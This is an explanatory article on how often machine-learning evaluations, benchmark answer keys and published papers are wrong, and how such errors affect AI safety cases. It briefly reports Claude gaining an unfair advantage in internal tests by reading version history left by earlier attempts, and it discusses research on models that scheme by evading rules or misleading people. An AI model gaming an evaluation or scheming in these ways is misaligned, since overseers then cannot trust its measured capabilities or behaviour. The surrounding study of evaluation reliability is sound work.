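# How often machine-learning results and evaluations are wrong, and what that means for AI safety cases

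## What an evaluation result consists of and how it can be wrong

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. In most evaluations, testers give the system a set of tasks, score its outputs and report a number, such as the share of tasks it solved. Researchers use these numbers to compare systems and track progress. Developers and governments also use them to judge whether a system is safe enough to release, and a wrong number can do more harm there than in a ranking of systems.

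Evaluation results are wrong often enough that people have begun to measure the error rate. Auditors have found mistakes in published papers, faulty test questions, scoring programs that reject correct answers, and scores that change when a different team runs the same test.

### From a question to a reported score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new language model can find security holes in software. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so the developer picks tasks that stand in for it. A common choice is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) points out that these challenges are easy to score because the solver has either captured the flag or not. The evaluation pipeline is everything between the model and the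 final percentage score, and each part of it can fail on its own.

An evaluation starts with test items, which are individual tasks or questions. A typical fault is a task that nobody could pass because a file is missing or the answer key contains a mistake. According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is most likely broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts.

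The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. Some prompts leave out a condition that the scoring enforces. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a published set of test tasks) for command-line work, found this problem. For example, a task might require a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs it and collects its outputs. It should start every attempt from a clean environment but sometimes does not. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

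During the model run, the model works on the task, often over many steps and with tools such as a web browser. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. Outside conditions can prevent an agent from finishing its task, as happened in one benchmark when websites limited how many requests a visitor could make (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*). Under-elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out what the model can do, is harder to notice. For instance, they may have tried only one prompt or withheld a tool that a real user would have.

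A grader then decides whether each output counts as a success. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. Programs tend to grade too rigidly. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research, the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the answer in the key was "96.124991…".

Statistical analysis turns the passes and failures into the reported figure. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes a "time horizon" for each model: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on about 230 tasks and fits the curve

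$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the time horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls away as tasks get longer. Until March 2026 METR's code did not simply look for the values of *h* and β that best fitted the data. It also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, and so every curve came out slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so a flatter curve has to run further out before it drops to 50%, and the horizon came out too long. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

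The last stage is the written claim, which other people quote, and it often omits the uncertainty in the result. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a separate post on misreadings of the measure (METR, 2026), one author admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A headline that gives only the 4 hours 49 minutes makes the measurement seem more precise than it was.

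### Four meanings of "wrong"

People call a result wrong in four different situations, the mildest of which is an error that does not change the result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such an error in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. To grade a conversation, τ-bench's code resets the customer database, carries out the reference solution and compares the outcome with the agent's. It never restores the agent's version of the database. This is poor programming, but τ-bench's own software does not read the database again after grading, so its scores are unaffected.

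The same mistake produced a wrong number in Chen's own harness, which graded each conversation separately after it had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so an agent that made no changes would pass the database check. When Chen replayed the recorded actions from all 4,320 conversations against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent that had scored highest of the four dropped to third.

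Readers can draw wrong conclusions from a correct number. A model with a time horizon of four hours fails half the time on tasks that take people four hours, but many readers think they can hand it any shorter task. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Other readers take the horizon for the time a model can work alone, although models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR measured the original ones mostly on software and research tasks, and in a follow-up it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

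The remaining kind of error is a correct number from a test that does not measure what people say it measures. Psychologists call the missing property construct validity, a concept they developed for personality tests and other measures of things nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks. They describe a benchmark as a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In the widely used GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. When a benchmark lacks construct validity, the usual reason is that the task represents the phenomenon poorly. Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics exam, designed for students without calculators, that uses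 numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. Just over half of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measures its phenomenon. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

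Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case, again in τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent refuses them. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the ticket unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 38% is correct under the benchmark's rules, but it doesn't show any ability to handle airline tickets. Zhu and colleagues say such tasks lack task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. They distinguish it from outcome validity, which requires that a positive grade reflect real success. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" failed on outcome validity.

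An error rate therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as wrong. A reviewer who logs every slip in the code will report a far higher rate than one who logs only errors that overturn a conclusion. An error's category can also change, as when the τ-bench slip, which had been harmless, began to matter once somebody reused the code in another harness.

### Understating and overstating errors

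Errors can also understate or overstate how capable or dangerous a system is.

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, far below what it could do. An Anthropic researcher then found rigid grading, ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and Anthropic switched to a less constrained scaffold, the software through which a model uses its tools. The scaffold may account for part of the rise, but Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed.

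The errors in Chen's harness overstated the results and were unusually one-sided. After the correction, 1,244 conversations lost their pass and none gained one.

A single fault can also favour one system over another. METR found several tasks in its suite where the instructions told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grading required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated goal got better results, so a comparison using these tasks understates the performance of the model that follows instructions more closely.

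### Safety cases and the inability argument

Whether an understating or an overstating error does more damage depends on the argument that uses the result. For release decisions, that argument is increasingly a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other safety-critical industries followed. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has grown since 2024.

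The simplest kind is the inability argument, that the system could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. If the system may be capable of the harm, developers can instead argue that safeguards will contain the system (a control argument) or that it will consistently behave well (a trustworthiness argument). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability, and that developers would need other arguments once their systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds.

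The simplest inability argument about cyber misuse is that the model failed these tasks, so it would not help an attacker. Goemans and colleagues add the intermediate steps. They start from the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer uses capture-the-flag challenges as a proxy for the attack and tries to show that the system does not raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Google DeepMind describes the same pattern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where failure on tasks closely correlated with a dangerous capability counts as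 evidence that the model lacks it.

The conclusion follows only if the tasks predict success in a real attack well, the evaluation ran without material errors, and the testers did not under-elicit the model. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a step of the argument a defeater, and a grader that rejects correct flags would be one. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests at the point of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are one step among many. An inability argument has much less other support if the test turns out to be faulty.

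When an evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, errors that understate what a model can do are more dangerous than errors that overstate it. Suppose a test has 40 challenges, and the developer considers a model dangerous if it solves 20. The model solves 22, but the grader rejects five of its correct flags, so the report gives 17. The developer releases a model it would otherwise have held back, and nothing in the report looks odd. If instead a model solves 17 and receives credit for 22, the developer loses time and money by delaying the release or adding unneeded safeguards, but does not release a dangerous model.

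Errors that understate a model's capability are also harder to notice in this setting. An engineer who expects a model to do well will suspect a broken task if every score is zero, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, those are the scores a safe model would get. A developer has good reason to check the grader line by line when a low score is disappointing, and much less reason when it supports a release. Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater: commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system performs poorly.

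An evaluation result depends on both the model's score and the danger threshold, which comes from measurements or estimates of what people can do. If testers overestimate how well an apprentice performs, they set the threshold too high, and a model can stay below it while giving attackers real help.

When a test looks for bad behaviour in order to prove a danger, overstating errors are the main worry. Some researchers report that language models scheme, meaning that they strategically evade rules, mislead people or pursue ends that nobody gave them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this work with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and asks researchers to include control conditions, state their theories clearly and rely less on anecdotes. Without a control condition, a prompt that nudges the model towards deception may produce behaviour that is weak evidence of how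 the model acts otherwise, and the researchers then overstate the danger they have shown. An understating error in the same study would leave a real danger unproven. But if a developer later cites a clean result from that test as evidence that its model is trustworthy, understating errors become the main worry again.

### The base rate of error

A safety case contains a claim, and a reader has to decide how much confidence to place in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a claim and confidence in it with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow. If the forecaster's past predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, and that record is a fair guide to the future, a listener can be 95% confident in the prediction on the basis of the record.

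The base rate of error is the share of comparable evaluation results that turned out to be wrong. It serves as a starting estimate of how likely a particular result is to be wrong before anyone checks it. An error matters when its size and direction could change the conclusion that somebody wants to draw. For example, a five-point error on a score of 40% may be irrelevant to a safety case with a threshold of 90% but decisive for one with a threshold of 42%.

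The track record of evaluations is harder to interpret than a forecaster's because evaluations do not come in long, uniform series. Auditors often choose results that already looked suspicious, or benchmarks famous enough to attract scrutiny, so the error rates they find may not apply to ordinary results. An error rate is of little use without its denominator, how the auditors chose their sample, and whether the errors raised or lowered scores. Errors may also come in groups. After METR fixed a clear mistake in the penalty in its time-horizon code, its analyst took the mistake as a reason to look for others.

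## Estimating an error rate from an audit of papers

In an audit of papers, reviewers check a set of publications for mistakes and report how many they found. Estimating a base rate of error from that number requires deciding what to count, which mistakes matter, and which other papers the sample represents. Reviewers, whether people or language models, also miss real mistakes and report false ones, so the count needs correcting.

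### What to count, and in which papers

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examined 49 papers on software defect prediction, in which a program predicts which parts of other software contain bugs. The program's results can be summarized in a confusion matrix, a table that counts the buggy parts it caught, the buggy parts it missed, the bug-free parts it wrongly flagged and the bug-free parts it correctly passed. Papers often publish only percentages derived from this table. If a paper gives enough of them, a reader can work back to the four counts and check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other.

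Shepperd and colleagues found that 262 of 2,456 results (10.7%) were inconsistent, and that 16 of the 49 papers (33%) had at least one inconsistent result. They also looked for papers that ran many statistical tests without tightening the threshold for significance, which makes chance findings likely. In total, 22 papers (45%) had at least one of these two problems. The rate per result is more relevant to whether a reader should trust a single number in a table, but it depends heavily on a few papers, since one paper supplied 751 of the results.

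The denominator is easy to get wrong. The papers gave too little information to check 715 results, and leaving those out raises the error rate from 10.7% to 15%. Shepperd and colleagues make this mistake when they write that 22 of the 35 checkable papers contain errors. Their table gives 19 of 35, and the other three papers with errors are among the 14 with incomplete reporting.

The share of papers with an error also rises with the number of things in each paper that can be wrong. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used software to recompute p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. On average, 10.6% of the p-values in an article were inconsistent with the other statistics reported, and about half of the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value. If each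 p-value independently had a 10.6% chance of being inconsistent, an article with six p-values would have a 49% chance of containing at least one error. How serious an error must be to count matters as much as whether the rate is per p-value or per article. Only 1.6% of p-values were wrong in a way that may have changed the statistical conclusion, and about 13% of articles contained at least one such error.

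The choice of sample can raise the measured error rate. Shepperd and colleagues had collected their 49 papers for a different review, and they began the audit because a surprising number of them looked faulty. Their 45% error rate describes that set, and they warn that it may not represent other areas of machine learning.

Several of the same researchers later drew a random sample. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) searched a large publication database for work from 2019 to 2023 and randomly selected papers within each year, for a total of 101 out of an estimated 1,585 relevant papers. Two people read each paper. Across the sample, the readers found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

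Destefanis and colleagues counted different things, so their far worse-sounding result is not directly comparable with the 45%. Almost half of the issues they found concern reporting, such as a missing link to the code (82 papers) or a paywall (50 papers). More seriously, in 24 papers the researchers did not test their program on data it had not seen, which usually overstates performance, and in seven more the audit's readers could not tell whether they had. The new audit left out the confusion-matrix check, so it cannot show whether the earlier sample was typical in that respect. Both audits looked for uncorrected multiple tests, and found them in 7 of the 12 papers that needed a correction in 2019 and in 18 of the 46 papers that used significance tests in the later sample. With so few papers, that difference could easily be chance.

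Selection can also happen after sampling, when only some authors respond. Shortly before the submission deadlines of two computer-science conferences, Google offered authors an AI tool that looks for mistakes in manuscripts, then asked them whether it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.4% of 733 respondents at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said yes, as did 11.6% of 124 at STOC, a theory conference. But the tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. If each response stands for one paper and none of the authors who didn't respond had such an error, the share of reviewed papers with one would be about 6% across both conferences. These papers were also drafts, and some authors describe fixing the errors before they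 submitted.

### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

Suppose a language model checks 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain a serious mistake. It flags 60 of those 100, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 60%. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound papers, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%. An auditor who counts the 150 flagged papers might report an error rate of 15%, although the true rate is 10%.

If *p* is the true share of papers with a mistake and *q* the flagged share, then

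$$q = p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. AI researchers now use it when one language model grades the answers of another.

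The raw share can also be too low. If 300 of the 1,000 papers contained a serious mistake, the same checker would flag 180 of them plus 70 sound ones, giving a raw share of 25% when the true rate is 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the true rate at which the bias changes direction, which is 20% for this checker. Precision also depends on the true rate. It is 40% when 100 papers are faulty and 72% when 300 are, so a precision figure measured on one set of papers may not hold for another.

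The TPR and FPR are also estimates, and their uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the corrected error rate. If the auditor had measured each on 100 hand-checked papers, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected 10% would run from roughly zero to 22%, using Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the FPR, so running the checker on thousands more papers would barely narrow the interval.

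To measure a false-positive rate (FPR), an auditor needs papers that are known to be sound. Researchers who estimate how many papers were written by language models can use papers that predate ChatGPT. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), for example, takes its FPR from papers of 2020–2022. An auditor looking for mistakes can't select sound papers by date, because papers from every period contain mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on unaltered papers and then had to assess the flags separately, because the papers could already contain mistakes.

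The formula stops working at the extremes. If the flagged share is below the FPR, the estimate is negative, and if the checker flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI-agent conversations in which an automated check flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. A checker that flags nearly everything is just as uninformative. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and the answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

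### An audit of 2,500 AI papers

A much larger audit also flagged nearly every paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second call discarded false positives and marked any mistakes that were potentially substantive, meaning they could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them or cause non-obvious confusion. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 papers (99.2%), and an average of 4.66 per paper.

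The papers were sampled at random within each venue and spread evenly over the years. The sample includes about 200 ICLR papers for each year from 2018 to 2025, although ICLR submissions grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. Early years with few papers therefore count as much as recent years with many. Recent papers had more flags, so the average number of flags per paper across everything these venues published would probably be higher than 4.66.

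The formula for shares does not fit a count of mistakes per paper, because there is no fixed number of places where a mistake could occur. Precision and recall serve instead. Human annotators confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%, which leaves 3.9 real mistakes per paper. The checker found 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted in order to measure its recall. If it also finds 60% of the real ones, then the total per paper is

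$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

Bianchi and colleagues do not publish this figure, with good reason. They say only that their count may be conservative.

The precision estimate comes from 60 papers that already had at least one flag marked potentially substantive. Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers had such a flag. Nobody checked the flags in the other 73%, where real mistakes may be rarer and a larger share of flags may be false. The annotators also wrote the study, so they had an interest in the checker doing well.

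The recall figure is even less certain. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that they had co-written. Even if those 90 count as independent tests, the recall has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which gives a range of 5.5 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. The larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, which authors and peer reviewers have already missed. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares the two for a system that turns questions into database queries. Its automated checks newly withheld at least 70% of each kind of planted error, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to write harder errors because his first batch was too easy. The estimate would rise to 9.7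 mistakes per paper if the checker's recall on natural mistakes were 40%, and fall to 4.1 if recall were 80% and precision 70%.

The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer documents could explain some of the increase, because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the check on the first ten pages of each paper and still found a rise. But they did not measure precision or recall for each year. Many false flags came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text, and if either became more common, flags would increase without any change in the number of mistakes.

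For a safety case, the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake is more useful than the average count. The checker flagged such a mistake in 23.8% of the papers from ICLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 36.0% of those from TMLR. The formula applies because these are shares of papers, but it needs a TPR and an FPR for whole papers. The validation sample can't be used to estimate both rates, because every paper in it had a substantive flag. The table shows how the estimated share of papers with a substantive mistake changes under three illustrative pairs of rates.

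| Assumed rates for the checker | ICLR | NeurIPS | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | 23.8% | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| TPR 70%, FPR 10% | 23% | 35% | 43% |
| TPR 70%, FPR 20% | 8% | 22% | 32% |
| TPR 50%, FPR 5% | 42% | 57% | 69% |

These figures cover only mistakes that are visible in the text of a paper. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas, which play a small part in most evaluation reports. The text won't reveal a grader that rejects correct answers, or a harness that fails to reset a database, unless it describes the code in detail. The audit therefore gives a poor estimate of how often evaluation scores are wrong, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

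### Why most conclusions can stand when nearly every paper has a mistake

The claim that 99% of papers contain a mistake holds up fairly well if any mistake counts. The annotators rejected 53 flags in 60 papers, just under one per paper. If error-free papers attracted false flags at that rate and at random, about 59% of them would get at least one. With an FPR of 59% and a TPR of 100%, the formula gives about 98% as the share of papers with a mistake. But even a wrong cross-reference counts as a mistake here. A typical mistake is in a robotics paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

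Bianchi and colleagues also say that most of the mistakes are minor and leave the main conclusions unchanged. They base this on the judgement of their annotators, who rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, as substantive. The checker rated 76 as substantive, and both rated 62 as substantive. A substantive mistake need not overturn a paper's conclusions. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, which the annotator counted as substantive because it could mislead readers. In another, an invalid step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many of the 86 mistakes undermined a paper's main results.

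How easily a mistake can be repaired also indicates how serious it is. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and the annotators accepted 157 as correct, which is 65% of all the confirmed mistakes. The abstract's figure of 75.8% is a share of the 207 proposed fixes, although the abstract describes it as a share of the identified mistakes. Most of the mistakes were therefore local, although a local error can still change a result.

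Some published theorems are false as written but easy to repair. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into a language that computers can check. In 7 of the 50, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. An audit that counts false theorems would report an error rate of 14%, but a mathematician using the results would usually just add the assumption. The paper also reports mistakes in its own translations of 11 other papers.

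None of this directly shows that most conclusions stand. Shepperd and colleagues leave open whether the errors they found affect any conclusions, and Destefanis and colleagues say only that not all of the issues they found are fatal. Checking whether a conclusion stands requires correcting the error and redoing the analysis, or testing the claim on new data, and audits that rely on reading papers do neither.

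The mistakes that remain in published work may also tend to favor the results researchers expected. *There must be an error here!* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were almost 20% more likely to detect a coding error when it produced an unexpected result. This lends some support to the worry that developers who expect a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities will overlook errors that make the score too low.

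## Checking the questions and the answer key

An error in the answer key can lower a model's score, and readers of the report can't tell because the model appears to have missed the question. The direct way to find such errors is to answer the questions again and compare the results with the key. Researchers have done this for several well-known benchmarks and found that between a few percent and 42% of the items were faulty.

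### What can be wrong with an item

Researchers test image recognition models on the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so a model that recognises the bridge is marked wrong.

Written tests also have errors in their answer keys. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had experts review suspicious questions from nine benchmarks. The keyed answer to one medical question was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises. In a Thai exam, the software that read the scanned pages misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

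Other items have more than one defensible answer. Some medical questions ask for the "second most common" entry in a ranking that varies by place and year. An ImageNet photograph of a desk has the label "computer mouse", although it also shows a keyboard and a phone, which are both ImageNet classes.

In object detection, a model must find every object of certain kinds and draw a box around each. The usual labelling error is a missing box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four datasets and marked 40% more objects in the test images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The error rate they found depends heavily on which objects should count. Missing boxes amount to 44% of the original number under a loose criterion, but only 7% if an object must be at least 40 pixels high and about 80% of the annotators must agree on it.

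A faulty grader, like a wrong answer key, can give a correct answer a score of zero, but re-reading the questions won't reveal the fault.

### Re-annotating ImageNet

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, and at least 6% of those in ImageNet. They used software to flag labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, then paid people to check the flagged items. The true rates could be higher because nobody checked the items the software didn't flag.

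Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotated all 50,000 ImageNet photographs from scratch. Seven annotators, trained by the researchers, drew boxes around the objects a viewer would notice at once. They studied related classes together, wrote a working definition of each, and could look at suggestions from models. The team kept finding questions its rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and had to revise the rules midway.

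About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the 2021 lower bound. This includes the labels on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the list of classes. About another third of the photographs show objects from several classes.

The new labels may also be wrong. In an earlier test on difficult photographs, the annotators reviewed the cases where their labels differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of them. A 2020 relabelling of ImageNet put the share of wrong labels at 15.7%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the two relabellings and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs.

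Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score from 72.5% to 77.6% but left EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, at about 91.4%. Part of the rise comes from the scoring rule, which now accepts any valid label when a photograph shows several objects. The difference between the models probably comes from their training. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns patterns in how the dataset was labelled as well as the classes themselves, so it is sometimes marked correct for repeating a labelling mistake.

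Volkov and colleagues report that six of the many other test sets built on ImageNet's list of classes have labelling errors at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. They took the photographs on which two very different models gave the same answer, and counted how often this answer disagreed with the label. It disagreed 14.8% of the time in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they defeated an earlier classifier, and 2.6% of the time in ImageNet, which gives the ratio of 5.8. But they used corrected labels for ImageNet, so the 2.6% mostly measures how often both models are wrong, not the error rate of ImageNet's original labels, which is 12%.

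Subtracting the models' own mistakes gives a more useful estimate. By this estimate, at least 433 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A (5.8%) are mislabelled, and the figures for the other five sets range from 1.5% to 5.6%. These are lower bounds only if the two models make mistakes equally often on the new photographs, which is doubtful for a set chosen to be difficult. These estimates don't show that the derived sets have more wrong labels than ImageNet itself.

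### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

When models score nearly perfectly on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail. A model can fail an item because the question is difficult or because the answer key is wrong, and the new test keeps both kinds of item.

Guo measured the effect by running such filters on ImageNet and checking the photographs they kept against the new labels. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all photographs, 28% of those that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which are the hard questions a benchmark builder would want.

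If π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *f* the share of all items that survive, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

For the strictest filter, π is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and θ is 61%, which makes *c* about 21%. All 66 classifiers therefore failed on about one in five of the wrongly labelled photographs, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. Across Guo's filters, the share of wrong labels among the remaining photographs grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining photographs halved.

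The effect varies across published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard consists of photographs that a model could not classify even after zooming in on 324 parts of each. Guo matched about half of it to original ImageNet photographs and found that 32% of these had no correct label among the accepted answers. Based on one person's labels, the share in ImageNet-A is 10%, no higher than in ImageNet, but that person could not decide on 60 of the 200 photographs, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear photographs after the filter had run, which may have removed many of the errors.

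Guo has not yet published the matching analysis for text benchmarks. Hard questions can also leave errors in an answer key because few people can check the answers. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest problems were corrected or removed no more often (19 of 50) than the rest (128 of 300). Epoch AI does not say how many of the errors were in the answers rather than in the wording of the problems.

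Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. On that assumption, it concluded that 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. But 42% of the problems had errors, which could account for that entire 20%. The number of known errors mostly reflected how closely anyone had checked. In May 2026, a month before the full revision, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

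### How many failures come from the key

The effect of a fixed number of wrong keys depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong, that a model solves a share *a* of the sound items, and that it never matches a wrong key. Its score is then (1 − *e*)*a*, and the share of its marked failures that come from the key is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves 60% of the other items scores 57%. Errors in the key account for 5 of the 43 points it loses, or about 12%. For a model that solves 98% of the other items and scores 93.1%, they account for 5 of the 6.9 points lost, or about 72%.

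| Share of wrong keys | Model solves 60% of sound items | Model solves 90% | Model solves 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 85% |

*Share of marked failures that come from the key*

A wrong-key rate that was harmless when a benchmark was new can therefore dominate the results a few years later. Progress also becomes hard to see. If the next model solves 99% of the sound items instead of 98%, real failures halve, but marked failures fall only from 6.9% to 6.0%.

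GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has reached this stage. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised it along with fourteen other benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Truong and colleagues cite this revision for an error rate of about 5%, but in their own analysis they treat 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Both rates count only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also counted correct answers that the grader rejected, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, 28 of them because of the grader.

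When a benchmark is known to contain errors, people may also wrongly blame the answer key for a strong model's last few failures. Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems after careful cleaning, and that the old label errors had hidden these failures.

### When corrections change the ranking

Correcting an answer key often changes models' scores much more than their ranking. After the FrontierMath revision, scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When Guo scored models against corrected labels on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, none of the ten best models moved more than two places.

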